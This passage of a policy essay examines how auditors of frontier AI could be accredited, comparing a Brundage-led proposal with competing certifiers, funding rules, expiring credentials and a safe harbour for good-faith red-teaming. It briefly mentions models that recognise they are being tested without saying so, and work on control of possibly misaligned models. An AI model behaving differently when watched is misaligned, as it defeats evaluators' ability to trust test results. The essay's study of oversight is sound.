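Accreditation would begin at level 2. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialist subjects. People without accreditation could do limited jobs within an audit, such as technical analysis. Academic researchers could take extra training and audit part time, which would add to the very small workforce of auditors.

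A private non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and revoke accreditation. It could pay its staff more than a government would, but a government would have to approve its standards. To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues want the body to have varied funding and a board with "significant representation" from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

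Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. A certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how the company had released it. If the developer later gave the model access to email, the certificate could drop to a lower status until someone reviewed the change. This would prevent a company from advertising an old result for a new system, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a review. It also wouldn't keep the auditors' knowledge up to date, because their accreditation wouldn't lapse with the findings.

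### The view of safety behind the proposal

The proposal treats the company as the main thing to audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor could correctly clear a developer's public chatbot and still miss an internal research model with broader permissions. This is a good argument, and it partly answers critics who object to judging safety by testing a single model. But the audit covers only the company, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences against phishing in systems the developer doesn't run, such as email scanners.

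It also concentrates on harms that someone can trace to what a company did or failed to do, and leaves out the gradual loss of human skills, wider economic change, and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as it relies more on AI. Within that scope, more assurance means deeper access and a better chance of catching a developer that lies. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and the paper suggests using it to verify safety agreements between the United States and China. Someone who thinks most harm comes from ordinary products that work badly might spend several million dollars a year differently.

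The scope is still much broader than the FRONTIER Act's and includes emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and self-harm. However, the suggested endorsements cover capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a possibly misaligned model from doing damage), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity, but not psychology or public health. They are only examples, but if an accreditor adopted them unchanged, an expert on emotional dependence would have no specialist credential to earn.

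The affiliations of the paper's 48 authors help to explain these priorities. Five work at AVERI, three at METR, two at Apollo Research, two at AIUC, and one at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. Others are academics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No author lists an affiliation with a frontier developer, which is reassuring, but none lists one with a consumer group, trade union or public health body either. The authors don't all agree with everything in the paper, and only Brundage, as corresponding author, takes responsibility for all of it.

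The proposal is designed to avoid fixing one method. It would let auditors choose their own metrics and change an audit's scope as problems emerged, and it warns against locking in immature practices. But an accreditor would have to interpret those principles, and the evaluators best placed to advise it mostly come from the same small group of organisations.

### Several certifiers under one overseer

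If a single body runs the examination, its mistakes affect everybody. An overseer could instead approve several certifiers, each with its own examination, and hold them all to the same conduct rules. One certifier might specialise in testing models for dangerous abilities and another in harm to users. Evaluators who failed to persuade one certifier of their approach to safety could go to another or found their own.

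Candidates want to pass, however, so they may choose the most lenient certifier. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied a market with a similar incentive. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but a garage that passes a car that pollutes too much may keep the driver's repair business for years.

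The data covered 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only an organisation's own fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.

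New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. This is worrying for a plan that relies on new certifiers to challenge old ones, because a new certifier also needs customers quickly. But competition barely affected results for cars from model year 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to fake. Competition between certifiers would therefore be safer for skills with checkable answers, such as statistics, than for judgements about a portfolio.

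Studies of credit ratings suggest that the kind of competitor matters too. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that Fitch's two larger rivals became more generous as Fitch grew. By contrast, Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company responded more to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors paid, began to rate that company. A likely reason is that a company could take its business to Fitch, while Egan-Jones didn't need the company's business and could embarrass an agency that was too generous.

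Having users such as employers or insurers pay a certifier doesn't guarantee better work, though. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

Forestry offers a more hopeful example. Environmental activists and their allies founded one American certification programme, and the timber industry's national association founded a rival. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* reports that both programmes became more prescriptive over time, especially the activist-backed one, whose new requirements were more likely to cost companies money. Two views of good forestry survived, and neither programme loosened its written rules to match the other. The paper compares those rules but not how strictly inspectors applied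 them, and New York's garages cheated at the inspection stage.

An overseer could check for leniency by sending every certifier the same portfolios, disguised as ordinary applications, and publishing how many each one passed. It could also pay certifiers a fixed amount per candidate from a common fund, although a certifier that wanted more candidates would still have a reason to be lenient.

### Seats, votes and money

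Reserving seats on the committee that writes the standard is meant to prevent both capture and entrenchment. The HEC-C's commission reserved one of its seven seats for a member of the public. One outsider can object to a question but can't stop the others from approving it. A higher voting threshold would let a minority block answers. A committee of 12 might count an answer as correct only if nine members accepted it. If four seats went to dissenting evaluators and groups that AI affects, those four members together could keep a contested answer out of the examination.

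Dissenters could also block nearly everything, leaving an examination that covers very little. A committee that picks its own critics will tend to pick mild ones, so it would be better if outside groups nominated them, such as patients' organisations, trade unions and rival associations of evaluators. The dissenters would also need pay for their time.

Developers' engineers could advise the committee without deciding what the standard requires. A rule might allow developers two of the 12 votes, or none, and require them to publish their advice.

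Limits on funding are harder to design. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An evaluator that earned all its money equally from six developers would get almost 17% from each, which is above both limits. To bring each below 10%, it would need more than 40% of its income from other work. Large accounting firms already have that income, so the limits could favour them and drive out specialist evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

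A levy on developers would keep them from paying their auditors directly. A public or independent body would collect the money and pay the auditors, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or businesses that use AI, but don't recommend any one arrangement because the evidence is very limited. Whoever ran a common fund could favour evaluators from one school of thought, so the fund would need its own rules on conflicts of interest and would probably need to publish its reasons for each award.

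### Credentials and questions that expire

An expiry date protects buyers against obsolete knowledge and forces certifiers to reconsider old answers. Toxicologists on a British register have to renew every five years, and the HEC-C also lasts five. Five years would be reasonable for conduct and statistics but much too long for testing methods, given how fast the time horizons METR measures are growing. A certifier could let the basic certificate last five years and make an endorsement in testing AI agents expire after one.

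Approved methods could expire too. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to find that an assessor's methods had become obsolete before revoking its licence. Automatic expiry would require a method's supporters to show every year or two that it still worked, making it much harder for a method to stay approved just because nobody had reviewed it.

Accreditation that expires quickly favours large firms. If renewal cost $50,000 a year in fees and staff time, it would take a tenth of a $500,000 budget but only 0.05% of a $100 million one. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the requirements for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that they had largely left the market to the four biggest accounting firms. A certifier could charge small groups less and accept recent published work in place of another examination.

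Exam questions need a different kind of review. Antommaria and colleagues described the HEC-C's check for questions that strong candidates get wrong. This check can catch an ambiguous question, but not a wrong answer that the whole field accepts until new research refutes it, because strong candidates will keep giving that answer.

Suppose a certifier's exam required candidates to say that models that rarely mention being tested rarely recognise tests, and researchers then found that these models recognise tests without mentioning it. Anyone should be able to submit that evidence. The certifier could stop scoring the question, publish a decision within 60 days and re-mark the papers of candidates who had narrowly failed. Candidates who had failed would have a reason to submit weak challenges, so the certifier would need staff to handle them. It would also have to publish its old questions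 regularly so that outsiders knew what to challenge.

### Leaving the field open

If uncertified people are still allowed to evaluate AI, a bad standard can exclude them from some contracts but not from the field, and they can produce evidence that the standard is wrong. This means buyers will sometimes hire incompetent evaluators, but today's mostly voluntary arrangements already allow that.

A formal right to evaluate is not enough, because developers can suspend the accounts of researchers who break their terms of service. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime may look like someone planning one. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith testing, modelled on the norms that protect people who report software security flaws. It would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclosed their findings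 responsibly, avoided stealing or misusing sensitive information and obeyed other laws. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

Without waiting for legislation, developers could publish permission for this kind of testing, provide a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate against people who use it. Attackers could pose as researchers, but a promise with conditions would still let a developer act on evidence of harm.

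The proposal's safe harbour would protect only researchers who follow established best practices, which the new overseer might help define. A researcher with an unusual method could then lose legal protection for departing from the practices that the research was meant to question. It would be safer to limit the conditions to conduct, such as how researchers handle private data and dangerous findings, and let them choose their own methods.

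A safe harbour would not give anyone access to unreleased models. If developers gave early access only to certified evaluators, certification would become close to compulsory for some of the most important work. A developer could reserve, say, one place in ten for an uncertified group that met its security requirements, and let someone else choose the group.

### Doing without a credential

Another option is to judge evaluations without certifying the people who do them. Evaluators would publish their questions, metrics and standards for success before starting, as scientists do when they preregister a study, and afterwards release as much of the data as security allowed. Readers could then check whether an evaluator had changed the test after seeing the result.

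Track records could replace some of the information in a certificate. For example, before a model's release, an evaluator might forecast a 90% chance that nobody will publish a general way around the model's safeguards within 90 days. Of 20 such forecasts, about 18 should come true. An evaluator with only 12 correct would have been badly overconfident. New groups could build a record on public models without anyone's permission. But short-term forecasts can't show whether an evaluator is good at judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

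A second team could also repeat some evaluations as back-checks. Repeating one in five level 1 audits at full price would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each audit. Developers would also have to keep old versions of their models available. Nobody knows how well back-checks would work alone, because Duflo and colleagues tested them only in combination with other changes.

This approach is less likely than an examination to favour one school, since evaluators have to show their work rather than learn a syllabus. It is probably the better choice for buyers who can read a technical report, such as governments with their own testing institutes. A hospital or small insurer couldn't compare twenty evaluators' methods and forecasts, and would want somebody to rank them. Whoever ranked them would have much of the influence of a certifier, possibly without the obligations of one.

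### One scheme and its weakest point

An invented scheme could combine these safeguards as follows:

- A basic certificate covers conduct, statistics and reporting, and lasts five years.
- Optional endorsements, including one in harm to users, depend on portfolios and expire after a year or two. Raters from different schools judge each portfolio.
- Three certifiers compete for candidates. An overseer pays them from a levy on developers and secretly re-marks a fifth of their decisions.
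- The overseer's board has 12 members, with two seats for developers and four for dissenters and affected groups.
- Nobody needs a certificate to evaluate AI, and a safe harbour protects researchers who act in good faith.

The scheme is weakest where the overseer re-marks the certifiers' decisions. Suppose one of the three certifiers, founded by a new school, passes 18 of 20 portfolios, while the overseer's re-markers, who mostly come from older schools, would have passed only ten. The certifier may have been lenient to attract candidates, as New York's newer garages were, or it may have recognised good work that the re-markers didn't understand. The overseer can't tell which from the pass counts. If it punishes the certifier, the older schools regain control through a rule meant to prevent cheating.

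The overseer could tell its re-markers to count only errors that every school of thought recognises, such as wrong calculations, undeclared payments and missing results. That would protect honest dissenters, but it would also protect certifiers that are lax about everything else. Panels of re-markers from different schools would help a little, though a very new school might have nobody senior enough to sit on one.

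While certification is voluntary, it seems better to tolerate some laxity, because buyers can ignore a certifier they don't trust and uncertified evaluators can expose its mistakes. The choice would be harder if a government required the certificate, because a lax certifier could give unqualified people legal authority to approve a dangerous model, and a strict overseer could exclude a new school of thought from the work altogether.
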